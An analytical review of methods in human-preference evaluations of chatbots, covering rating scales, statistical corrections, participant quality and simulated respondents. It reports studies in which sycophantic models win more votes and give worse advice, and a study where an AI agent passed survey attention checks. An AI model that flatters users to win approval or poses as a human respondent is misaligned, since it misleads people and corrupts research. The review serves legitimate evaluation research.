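PRISM's slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not try to match their earlier scores. A slider records how much better one answer is than another. For example, ratings of 90, 88 and 30 show two good answers and a bad one, whereas a ranking shows only the order. Analysts can still convert the ratings into a ranking if they need one.

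The extra detail in slider ratings is less reliable than it looks. PRISM's ratings cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the scale, and at 50, the slider's default position. If a participant leaves two sliders untouched, the analysis counts a tie between answers they may never have compared. People also use the scale differently. Kirk and colleagues later wrote that it might have been smarter to have people rank the answers, or to collect both rankings and ratings.

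HUMAINE participants say which model was better by choosing A, B or a tie. *HUMAINE* argues that such comparisons are more reliable than scores from 1 to 5 and help people notice small differences. However, a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. There is also no "both are bad" option, so a tie may mean that both answers were good or that both were bad.

Participants answer this question five times, about

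- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapts to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner, which comes last.

Someone who has just preferred A on three qualities may feel obliged to name A as the overall winner. Prolific could check whether the order of the questions matters by asking half the participants for the overall winner first.

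### From thirty ratings to four

Petrova and colleagues chose the four specific qualities after a pilot study with 514 people, recruited to resemble the American population. Each person completed six everyday tasks:

- following up on a job application
- planning a week's meals around dietary restrictions
- arranging a trip to Europe
- learning about day trading
- finding gift ideas
- choosing a product to buy.

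Participants used a different model for each task, in random order, and exchanged at least four messages with each. They then rated the model on 30 scales covering qualities such as accuracy, tone, memory for context and cultural awareness. If everyone finished, this produced about 92,500 ratings from 3,084 conversations.

The researchers reduced the 30 scales to four with factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. They also tested a theory that people judge five separate qualities, including task effectiveness and reasoning. The estimated correlation between those two was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the analysis did not separate them. Petrova and colleagues concluded that participants do not seem to make many of these fine distinctions.

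Four qualities may still be too many. In the same analysis, adaptiveness merged with task effectiveness and reasoning, but it became a separate question in the main study. To support the final four, the paper reports Cronbach's alpha values from 0.89 to 0.97. Alpha measures how closely the ratings within a set agree and has a maximum of 1. For the eight ratings behind task performance, 0.97 implies that a typical pair had a correlation of about 0.8. But alpha does not test whether one set differs from another, so it would be just as high if all 30 ratings reflected the same general impression.

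Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for when someone who likes a thing overall rates all its qualities highly. PRISM shows signs of this effect. Participants who rated their chosen models highly for fluency also tended to rate them highly for factual accuracy and helpfulness, although fluent answers can be wrong.

Part of the overlap between the scales in the pilot may come from some raters giving high marks to everything. This makes the scales correlate across people, even if each person distinguishes between them. Generous raters don't have this effect when they compare two models, so the main study may separate the qualities better than the pilot did.

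The main results suggest that it does, at least partly, because many models' ranks changed from one question to another. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for task performance but eighth for both communication style and adaptiveness. (The top of these separate rankings is less clear. The paper's results put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every question, while its discussion puts a DeepSeek model first on communication style.)

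### Why most answers about trust are ties

Participants chose a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in 10% when choosing an overall winner. Of the 23,978 comparisons, about 8,400 therefore had a winner on trust and about 21,600 had an overall winner, so the trust ranking is much less certain.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that people may find safety hard to judge from a short conversation about a topic they chose. *HUMAINE* adds that the question may often not apply. A chat about football gives a model few chances to behave unethically, and a participant who thinks the question is irrelevant has no better option than a tie. PRISM let people mark a quality as not applicable, which would have separated these cases.

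The wording probably contributes to ties as well, because the question combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. A rater who notices that A is more open about its limits and that B gives more cautious advice could sensibly choose a tie.

The topic labels already in HUMAINE's data could help decide between these explanations. If the models are equally safe, ties should be about as common in conversations about health as in those about sport. If the safety question often doesn't apply, health should produce fewer ties, since bad medical advice can do harm. I think the second result is more likely, because few everyday requests raise any question of safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend separate tests with sensitive subjects or high-stakes advice, where the safety question would apply.

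Participants chose an overall winner in all but 10% of comparisons. A small advantage on any one quality is enough to decide this vote, and participants named a winner on communication style in at least 80% of comparisons. The low tie rate therefore does not show that the chosen model was much better.

### Checking effort during the conversation

A minimum length creates a problem because people who have nothing more to ask must keep typing to get paid. HUMAINE therefore used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to check messages as they came in for one-word replies, repeated or pasted text, sudden changes of subject and attempts to cheat. Participants who were flagged got advice on how to do better, and were removed from the study at the third warning. This happened to fewer than 1.6% of them.

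The low figure is reassuring only if the monitor caught most of the careless participants, and Petrova and colleagues don't report its error rate. The monitor checked what people wrote, not whether they read the answers, so someone could send three thoughtful messages and then click at random. Measuring time spent on the page, or repeating a comparison with the models' positions swapped, would check the votes more directly.

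The warnings may also make conversations less natural. "Shorter" and "why?" are valid messages to a chatbot, and people do change the subject. If participants learn to write full sentences and stay on one topic, the study will include fewer of the short messages and topic changes that models have to handle outside it.

A monitor for low effort can also miss people who let a chatbot write for them, since the chatbot's messages look careful. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants not to do this and warned that they would lose their pay if they did, but had no technical safeguard against it. They later inspected 100 texts and judged all to be human-written. Even if they could spot every artificial text, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This was also in late 2023, and later models write more convincingly.

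### Whether early and late votes agree

There is little evidence on how often people keep the preference they formed after the first answer. If they nearly always do, Arena's short battles are enough, and HUMAINE's longer conversations are an unnecessary expense.

LMArena compared scores based only on first votes with scores based on all votes in a session, including those cast after users continued the conversation. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena took Claude's higher score as a sign that the model does well in longer conversations.

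But later votes differ from first votes in more than conversation length. The new models have to continue from an answer that another model may have written, which does not happen when someone uses a single chatbot. This seems to explain much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second, because the decline was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The people who continue after voting may also have different tastes and harder tasks than those who leave.

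Models differ in how well they answer over the course of a conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to an equivalent single message. If the answer from the conversation wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model's answers worse. *TurnWise* finds that this ability is distinct from skill at single messages, so a ranking based on first answers could mislead people who hold long conversations. The paper measures the quality of answers but does not establish whether voters would notice the difference.

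A direct test needs both judgements from the same person. Annotators for *InterMT* (2025) judged individual turns as well as whole conversations, which suits this test, but software agents built the conversations, which combine text with images. HUMAINE could ask a random half of its participants to choose an overall winner after the first turn and again at the end. The other half would vote only at the end, which would show whether an early vote makes people reluctant to change their minds.

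## How multi-turn conversations are analysed

A long conversation produces many ratings, but they all come from one person. Someone who rates generously will probably do so in every turn and conversation, so extra ratings from the same person add less information than ratings from new people.

### What repeated ratings are worth

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If each person supplies *m* observations, and any two observations from the same person have a correlation of *r*, then

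$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one person's *m* observations. If the observations were independent, this variance would be *m* times the variance of one observation. Correlation adds *r* times the variance of one observation for each of the *m*(*m*−1) ordered pairs, which makes the total 1 + (*m*−1)*r* times as large as it would be under independence.

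PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people, or 5.7 each. If *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.95, and the conversations are worth about 4,100 independent ones. Counting smaller units adds little:

| Unit in PRISM | Number | Per person | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,011 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4,100 |
| Participants' messages | 27,172 | 19.5 | 4.7 | 5,800 |
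| Rated answers | 68,371 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 6,500 |

The last two figures are probably too high, since two ratings from one conversation should be more alike than two from different conversations. The effective number can never exceed the number of people divided by *r*, which is 6,980 here, so an organiser who needs a higher number has to recruit more people.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but later research supports it. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of PRISM's participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026). Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model about four kinds of subject and rated every conversation from 0 to 100. Ratings from the same person correlated at 0.22 to 0.25.

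Choices were less correlated than ratings, because a person's generosity cancels out when they compare models. The correlation in whether people picked one particular version was 0.06 after the first answer and 0.17 after the whole conversation. The statistical model used for these two figures gives higher correlations than the yes-or-no choices themselves would show. The table therefore describes the precision of an average rating and would overstate the loss of precision when comparing two models rated by the same people.

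The formula also assumes that everyone contributes equally. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, there were about three votes per voter code on average, but the most active 1% averaged 70. When contributions are this uneven, *m* should be an average weighted by how many votes each person cast, which is at least 17 in this log. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is then at least 2.6, rather than the 1.2 given by *m* = 3.

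### Allowing for the person

One remedy is to calculate *clustered standard errors*. For an ordinary standard error, analysts square each rating's difference from the average and add up the squares. For a clustered one, they first add up each person's differences, then square each person's total and add up those squares.

Suppose two people give two ratings each, and the average is 60. If one person gives 70 twice and the other gives 50 twice, the squared distances from the average add up to 400. The clustered method adds each person's distances together before squaring them, which gives 800, so the clustered standard error is 41% larger than the ordinary one. If both people give one 70 and one 50, each person's distances cancel and the clustered standard error is zero, which is a good reason not to use the method with only two people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered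 standard errors as a sliding scale between treating each cluster as a single observation and treating every observation as independent.

According to *GYROval* (2026), the usual minimum is about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model of the clusters for small samples. PRISM has plenty of participants overall, but some groups are too small, such as the 18 participants from Japan and South Korea.

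The other remedy is to estimate an adjustment for each person, with partial pooling. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues treated each rating as the sum of an average, an effect of the model, an effect of the subject, an adjustment for the person and a remainder. The standard deviation was 12 points for the personal adjustments and 22 for the remainder. The correlation between ratings by the same person is the adjustments' share of the combined variance of these two parts, 144/(144 + 476), or 0.23.

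Pairwise votes need a separate adjustment for how much each person likes each model. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model with one term for each listener's view of each speech system and another for their tendency to pick the first or second recording.

An analysis that ignores differences between people can reach a different conclusion from one that accounts for them. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models and ordinary models. Readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in at least 99.9% of 10,000 random redraws of the story pairs. Once the analysis also allowed for differences between readers, the preference was no longer statistically significant.

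### Sorting conversations by topic

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages in four steps:

1. A language model converted each message into 768 numbers, called an *embedding*. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A program called UMAP reduced the 768 numbers to 20 while keeping similar messages close together.
3. Another program, HDBSCAN, searched for dense groups, which became the 22 topics.
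4. GPT-4 Turbo named each group from its most typical words and most central messages.

Nobody had to choose the topics in advance, but the boundaries between them are imprecise. For example, the travel topic includes "Do you speak Dutch?", and the topic about gender and LGBTQ+ identity includes questions about equal pay.

Kirk and colleagues then ran a regression for each topic, predicting whether a message belonged to it from the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and from the type of conversation. Each coefficient for a trait estimates how much more or less likely a group was to raise the topic than a reference group, such as women compared with men, with the other predictors held fixed. They clustered the standard errors by person because someone who asks about religion once may well do so again.

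Of the 638 coefficients linking traits to topics, 73 (11%) were significant. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Black participants raised climate change less often than white participants did. The 11% measures how many differences this sample could detect, not how large they are, so a bigger study would probably find more.

### Different questions can look like different tastes

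These differences matter because models are good at different things. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking about aliens more than women do, when GPT-4 is weak on that topic. GPT-4 would then do worse among men even if men and women judged every answer alike.

The next table shows the same problem with invented numbers. Everyone prefers model A for recipes and model B for politics, to exactly the same degree.

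| | Share of questions about recipes | A's votes on recipes | A's votes on politics | A's votes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 70% | 70% | 40% | 61% |
| Older people | 30% | 70% | 40% | 49% |

Model A leads among younger people and trails among older people, although age has no effect on taste. Analysts can correct for the groups' different topics by comparing the groups within each topic or by giving both groups the same mix of topics. With half the questions on each topic, A gets 55% in both groups.

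The correction depends on how well the topics group similar questions. PRISM's health topic includes a question about running shoes for bad knees and one about curing reactive arthritis, and a model could easily be better at one than the other.

Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked for opening messages that were almost the same. They found 273 groups of such messages, containing about 1,030 messages, or 13% of the total. (The paper gives 3.4%, but that is the number of groups divided by the total number of messages.) In 84% of the groups, the people were at least as varied as expected for a random sample of the same size, allowing for chance. In one group, 14 people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious.

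Under the strictest definition of "almost the same", both the messages and the answers matched in 124 cases. The highest and lowest ratings in each case differed by 36 points on average, close to the figure for identical answers. For instance, two people who asked which religion is best got nearly identical refusals to choose and rated them 67 and 90. But there are too few matches to rank 21 models separately for each demographic group, and the three largest groups of messages are greetings such as "Hello".

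Topic matters less when the models' relative strengths are similar across topics. *PRISM-X* found no significant evidence that preferences between the four versions of Llama depended on topic. Preferences between models from different companies are more likely to depend on it, and in the original study the ranking did change with the type of conversation.

### Labels made by a language model

Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to assign each HUMAINE transcript one of 17 task types and one of 20 subject areas, or *domains*. The model also scored the task's complexity, whether the user achieved their goal, and how satisfied and engaged the user seemed, each from 1 to 5.

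After requests for information, the most common task was personal advice, at 10.5%. The largest domains were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). Several of the task types overlap. For example, someone who asks how vaccines work could be seeking information, doing research, learning or getting a tutorial. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also contain a sample answer with the task type "information seeking", which may have encouraged it to choose that label.

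The paper reports 41 domains, but the instructions list only 20, and it does not explain the difference. GPT-4.1 probably made up some labels. The list has no label for politics, and the sample answer uses "religion" instead of the listed "religion and philosophy". If GPT-4.1 used both religion labels, conversations about the same subject would be split between them.

The scores for achieving the goal are suspiciously high. GPT-4.1 was instructed to grade strictly and use the whole scale, yet 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5. A 5 means the model went beyond what the user asked for, and the average of 4.32 implies roughly 40% of conversations scored 5. GPT-4.1 graded only the text, so its scores can't reflect whether a recipe worked or whether the user later found a mistake.

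These scores also vary little, which limits how well they can explain the votes. Each comparison involves two conversations, so if 7.4% of conversations fell short, both models succeeded in at least 85% of comparisons. Participants still named an overall winner in 90% of comparisons. When both models succeeded, the goal score can help explain the choice only if one model got a 4 and the other a 5.

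Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research and internal testing as validation, but give no rate of agreement with human labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score several traits more than once and found correlations above 0.88 between runs. This shows that the scores are consistent, but the model could be making the same mistakes each time. A better check would be to have two people label a few hundred conversations, then compare the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other.

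Labelling errors do not affect HUMAINE's main ranking, which uses only the participants' votes. They do affect any attempt to explain those votes.

### Predicting the vote from the transcript

In June 2026, Prolific reported an attempt to predict, from the conversation alone, which model a participant would choose. The predictors included the answers' length, structure, hedging and flattery, plus quality scores from a language model. The best versions were right about 66% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because the analysis left out ties.

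Prolific then tried several ways to do better:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from embeddings of the text | About 59% correct |
| Have a language model read both answers and pick a winner, in some tests with the participant's past reasoning | Changed accuracy by about 1 point |
| Divide participants into hidden types with different preferences | No improvement |
| Have a language model explain known votes, turn the explanations into new features, and score those without showing the votes | 1.4 points worse |

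The last result is a reason for caution, because the language model's confident explanations of votes it had been given did not help to predict other votes.

Prediction was easy when one answer was clearly better and hard when the two were close. Some of the missing 34% may be due to things the features do not capture, such as whether an answer suited the person's situation. Some may be because the same person would choose differently on another day. To separate these two causes, Prolific would have to show people the same comparison twice, which it plans to do.

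*PRISM-X* gives a rough idea of the inconsistency, because participants both ranked and rated the same four conversations. Excluding ties, the rankings and ratings agreed on the order of about 79% of pairs. We would expect this if each answer independently matched the person's underlying preference 88% of the time. A perfect predictor of that preference would then match 88% of answers, well above 66%. The figure for HUMAINE could be lower, because its participants often compare models of similar strength and because PRISM-X's participants gave both answers within minutes.

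Prolific's other argument that 66% is a natural ceiling compares two different kinds of percentage. A single factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' answers to the five questions, and Prolific thinks the match with 66% accuracy is probably not a coincidence. But guessing gives 50% accuracy and explains none of the variation, and 66% accuracy on evenly split votes corresponds to explaining only about 10% of it.

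A more useful baseline for the 66% accuracy would be a prediction based only on the models' names. If the higher-ranked model wins 60% of votes in a typical pair, always choosing it gives 60% accuracy, and the transcript adds only six points. Prolific does not report this baseline.

### Flattery, length and substance

A weak predictor of single votes can still show which features help an answer win. Prolific measured each feature's effect with odds ratios for 49,383 votes, using a language model's scores for the features. *Sycophancy* means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

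| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio after allowing for model strength | Resulting share of votes in an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

An odds ratio above 1 means the answer with more of the feature tends to win. The last column uses the middle figures and an advantage of one standard deviation.

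The control for model strength is necessary because flattery may be common among models that win for other reasons. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes regardless of how much either model flatters, and A flatters more in 80 of 100 votes. A wins 48 of those 80, and B wins 8 of the 20 in which B flatters more. The more flattering model therefore wins 56 of the 100 votes, even though flattery has no effect on the votes.

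To remove this effect, analysts can compare votes on the same two models. If A wins 60% of those votes whether or not it flatters more than B, flattery has no effect. If A wins more often when it flatters more, the increase is the effect of flattery. Prolific does this for all pairs at once by adding each model's Bradley–Terry score to the calculation. As *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* explains, a feature can then explain only differences within systems, not between them.

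Prolific's figures imply that models with higher sycophancy scores tend to win more. Allowing for model strength lowered the odds ratio for sycophancy from 1.33 to 1.12. If weak models flattered more, flattering answers would lose more often, and allowing for strength would have raised the ratio. Prolific instead attributes about 60% of the original effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic.

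The lower figure may also be an underestimate. If a model wins partly because it always flatters people, the control counts that advantage as part of its general strength.

Prolific also calculated a ranking that removes the advantage models gain from flattery, length and unjustified confidence. It correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary ranking, though Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. A feature that slightly helps every model that uses it can influence many votes without changing the order much.

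The result for length conflicts with *PRISM-X*, where each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Those answers averaged only about 260 to 355 characters, so a longer one could easily contain more useful information. The two studies may also have measured different things, and people may like fuller answers but dislike padding. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If it had counted words, the figure would be close to half, so it probably used a rough verbosity score on which most pairs tied.

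### Whether flattery causes the preference

The link between flattery and votes could also arise because people who like an answer prompt more flattery. In *PRISM-X*, when users praised or agreed with a model more than usual, the model tended to be more sycophantic in its next message, and the reverse was also true. HUMAINE reduces this problem by sending the same messages to both models, but it does not assign flattery at random.

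*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict between two people and then saw an AI response that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

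In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet its advice seems to have been worse for them. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than the other participants and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

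These experiments show that flattery can cause people to prefer an answer, which Prolific's data alone cannot show. They do not measure the size of the effect in a typical HUMAINE vote. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where people have a strong reason to want support, while most HUMAINE conversations are requests for information. Their participants also saw only one kind of response. Someone who sees a flattering answer next to a frank one may notice the flattery and discount it.

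Recruiting a more representative sample probably would not remove the preference for sycophantic models. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects on people's view of the conflict barely changed after they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. PRISM's participants were varied, but training versions of Llama on their ratings still made them more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. When PRISM's participants returned two years later, they preferred the trained versions to the original.

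## How well paid and simulated participants stand in for the public

A paid sample can match the census on demographics and still misjudge a close contest. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 Americans from an online marketplace, taken just after the November 2024 presidential election. Weighted by age, gender, education, ethnicity and region, the sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, close to the real result of 50% to 48%. This accuracy was partly luck, because Harris led by 6 points once Mercer removed everyone who had failed an automated quality check and reweighted the rest.

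Careless participants had tended to say they voted for Trump, perhaps because they were just naming the winner, and their answers had hidden the Democratic lean of the other participants. Once they were removed, the sample was off by about 4 points in each candidate's share, even though it matched the population on every trait used in the weights. This is the same error as in the example of the million volunteers, and a chatbot study has no election result that would reveal it.

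### Who joins a panel

Everyone on an online panel has internet access and is willing to do small jobs on a screen. Pew Research Center's yearly reference survey gives an idea of whom this leaves out. It invites people by post to answer online, then sends a paper form to those who don't, and anyone can phone instead. *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that 2,473 people answered online, 2,694 on paper and 344 by phone. An online-only survey might have missed more than half of them. Many of those who answered on paper surely have internet access, but a chatbot study can't offer them a paper form.

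Language requirements also exclude some people. Pew interviews its panel in English and Spanish, but PRISM accepted only fluent English speakers. Under PRISM's rule, a quota for Hispanic participants would be filled without anyone who mainly speaks Spanish.

Prolific's American participants are also more educated and more experienced with AI than the public, even when the sample matches the public on age and sex. Experience could greatly affect preferences, because someone who uses chatbots every day may have learned to distrust a confident answer that might impress a newcomer. Organisers could ask participants how often they use chatbots and compare the answers with a random sample, such as the one in which Pew found that about half of American adults used them. If 85% of a panel uses chatbots, the organisers can weight the results by chatbot use, provided that the panel's few non-users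 resemble non-users in the public.

Some participants take one AI study after another, which gives them far more experience than any ordinary user. HUMAINE paid people to return, and most of its votes came from people who had made at least two comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harder to please but didn't change which answers they preferred, which is mildly reassuring. A direct test would compare the votes of people in their first AI study with those of people in their fiftieth.

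A fixed fee also rewards speed. HUMAINE paid about £2.25 for a task that typically took 15 minutes, so someone who finished in eight earned almost £17 an hour instead of £9.

### People who pretend to be eligible

Payment also attracts people who lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people shared advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. Much of what looked like the work of bots was done by people in other countries who spoke little English.

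These people do not spread themselves evenly across a sample. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* tested three opt-in samples, whose participants had volunteered online, and three panels recruited at random. It compared their answers on 25 subjects, such as smoking and government benefits, with figures from high-quality government surveys:

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, random panels |
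|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 11.2 points | 3.6–3.8 points |
| Aged 30–64 | 7.5 points | 1.7–2.6 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7–2.6 points |
| White | 5.8 points | 1.7–2.6 points |
| Black | 7.2 points | 3.6–3.8 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points | 3.6–3.8 points |

The false answers probably come from people who only claim to be young or Hispanic. Only 0.1% of American adults had received three or four of the benefits in question within a year, but 6% to 9% of the opt-in participants said they had, including 16% to 19% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. People who answer "yes" to everything probably also answer "yes" when asked if they are Hispanic. The survey's menu of birth years started with the latest, so pretending to be 20 took less scrolling than pretending to be 70.

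The resulting errors can be large. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question for *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 3% agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey, 24% of the participants who called themselves Hispanic said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

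Participants who misreport their identity could create false group differences in a chatbot ranking. Suppose that people in every group choose model A over model B 70% of the time, and that a study has 1,000 participants, 50 of whom click at random. If 30 of those 50 claim to be Hispanic and the study has 120 real Hispanic participants, then a fifth of the votes labeled Hispanic are random. A gets 66% of those votes and 69.5% of the rest, so Hispanic people seem to like A less than others do, although their preferences are the same.

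Quotas could make this worse because places for scarce groups stay open longest, so someone who lies about belonging to one has a better chance of getting in. Weighting could then give those false answers extra influence.

Pew's participants came from marketplaces and other open sources, so these error rates may not apply to Prolific, where people have lasting accounts. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants. People from Prolific and CloudResearch, an American recruitment platform, were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than people from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics or a student pool, though careful participants can still be unrepresentative. A participant who gave good data cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on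 Qualtrics.

### Testing the filters

Mercer's survey was also an independent test of three ways to remove bad participants. One was a set of trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). Another was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening, which checks a person's device and asks a few questions before the survey starts. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national file of registered voters.

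| Filter | Participants removed | Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Extra votes for an option when listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions worked about as well as Sentry and removed far fewer people. Matching participants to the voter file made the data worse because half the sample refused to give a name and address, and most of those who refused were honest participants who valued their privacy.

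The last column matters for pairwise votes because the model on the left gains an advantage if people favour whatever comes first. Organisers can cancel this advantage by randomly swapping the models' positions, but the careless votes still pull every result towards 50–50.

### Answers written by AI

Participants can also have a chatbot do the work. In a small early study, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts, a task that chatbots do well. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* later reported a survey in which 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. It also found that AI-written answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones.

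A chatbot study asks for a lot of writing, so participants are strongly tempted to have ChatGPT write their messages. Those who do may still read the answers and choose honestly. But if many people do this, their conversations become more alike, and differences in what groups want from a chatbot become harder to see.

An AI agent that completes the whole study is a more serious problem, because its votes replace a person's. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built such an agent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

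Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel undetected. An agent on Prolific or CloudResearch would need an account with a believable history, and would have to get past device checks and comparisons with other accounts. Westwood had not tested whether an agent could do this. One of the paper's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

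The best measurement of how often this happens also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and that used the company's own detector. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies, and about 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

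That trial was small. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of humans would flag none of 124 slightly more than half the time, so the few flagged responses from the 12 companies could be false alarms. The detector can catch ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent, but it might miss a new agent. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific has not released it.

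Still, the result fits what Mercer found in late 2024, when about 1% of written answers looked AI-generated, though subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. At that level the effect on a ranking is small. Suppose people split evenly between two models and AI agents choose the first 90% of the time. The first model would get 50.4% of the votes if agents cast 1% of them, and 56.4% if agents cast 16%.

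The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from simple scripts. Three chatbots that were given the survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. A stricter attention check would therefore remove more people and keep the best chatbots.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers want to openly use language models to answer on behalf of groups that are hard to recruit. They may describe a type of person to the model or build a *digital twin* of a real person from detailed information about them.

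Pew compared digital twins with its own polls and found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Giving a model detailed information about the person it simulates helps little. In a comparison of twins and their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona (summarised in Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*).

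*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) asked three leading models to answer survey questions as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment. The questions came from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada and covered seven subjects, including health, work and politics. The models predicted the groups' answers less accurately than using the survey's overall average for every group. They were least accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities. The models made groups look too similar on some subjects and too different on others.

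Simulated respondents can miss a real difference between groups and show a false one on the same question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) predicted the answers to new questions before people had answered them, including one about how long they kept their windows open. The simulation showed almost no difference between city and county residents, but city residents actually kept their windows open longer. It also showed Black people keeping them open for less time than white people, but the real difference was small and in the other direction.

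Models can even reverse a large difference between groups. In a Pew survey, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that seven models predicted atheists would be more likely to say this. Models reproduced differences by income more accurately, at 71% of their real size, and reversed fewer than one in ten. The best models still reproduced only about 60% of the differences between groups in that survey.

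The results are better when a simulator has some real answers to work from. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured 16 models in units of real people. A simulator is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. This is the same idea as Meng's effective sample size. If *n* randomly chosen people give an average of *x̄* and the simulator predicts *c*, the best combination is

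$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + r\,c}{n + r}$$

and it is as accurate as a random sample of *n* + *r* people. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents on older surveys and 49 on polls taken after its training. Combining all 16 models on the older surveys raised the 23 only to 25, because the models make the same mistakes.

For demographic and political groups, Bang and colleagues used 246 questions from weekly American polls by The Economist and YouGov. The last column converts their results into a typical error for an evenly split yes-or-no question.

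| Source of the estimate for a group | Worth in people from that group | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The poll's overall result | 15 | 13 points |
| The simulator alone | 27 | 10 points |
| The simulator, given the overall result | 163 | 4 points |

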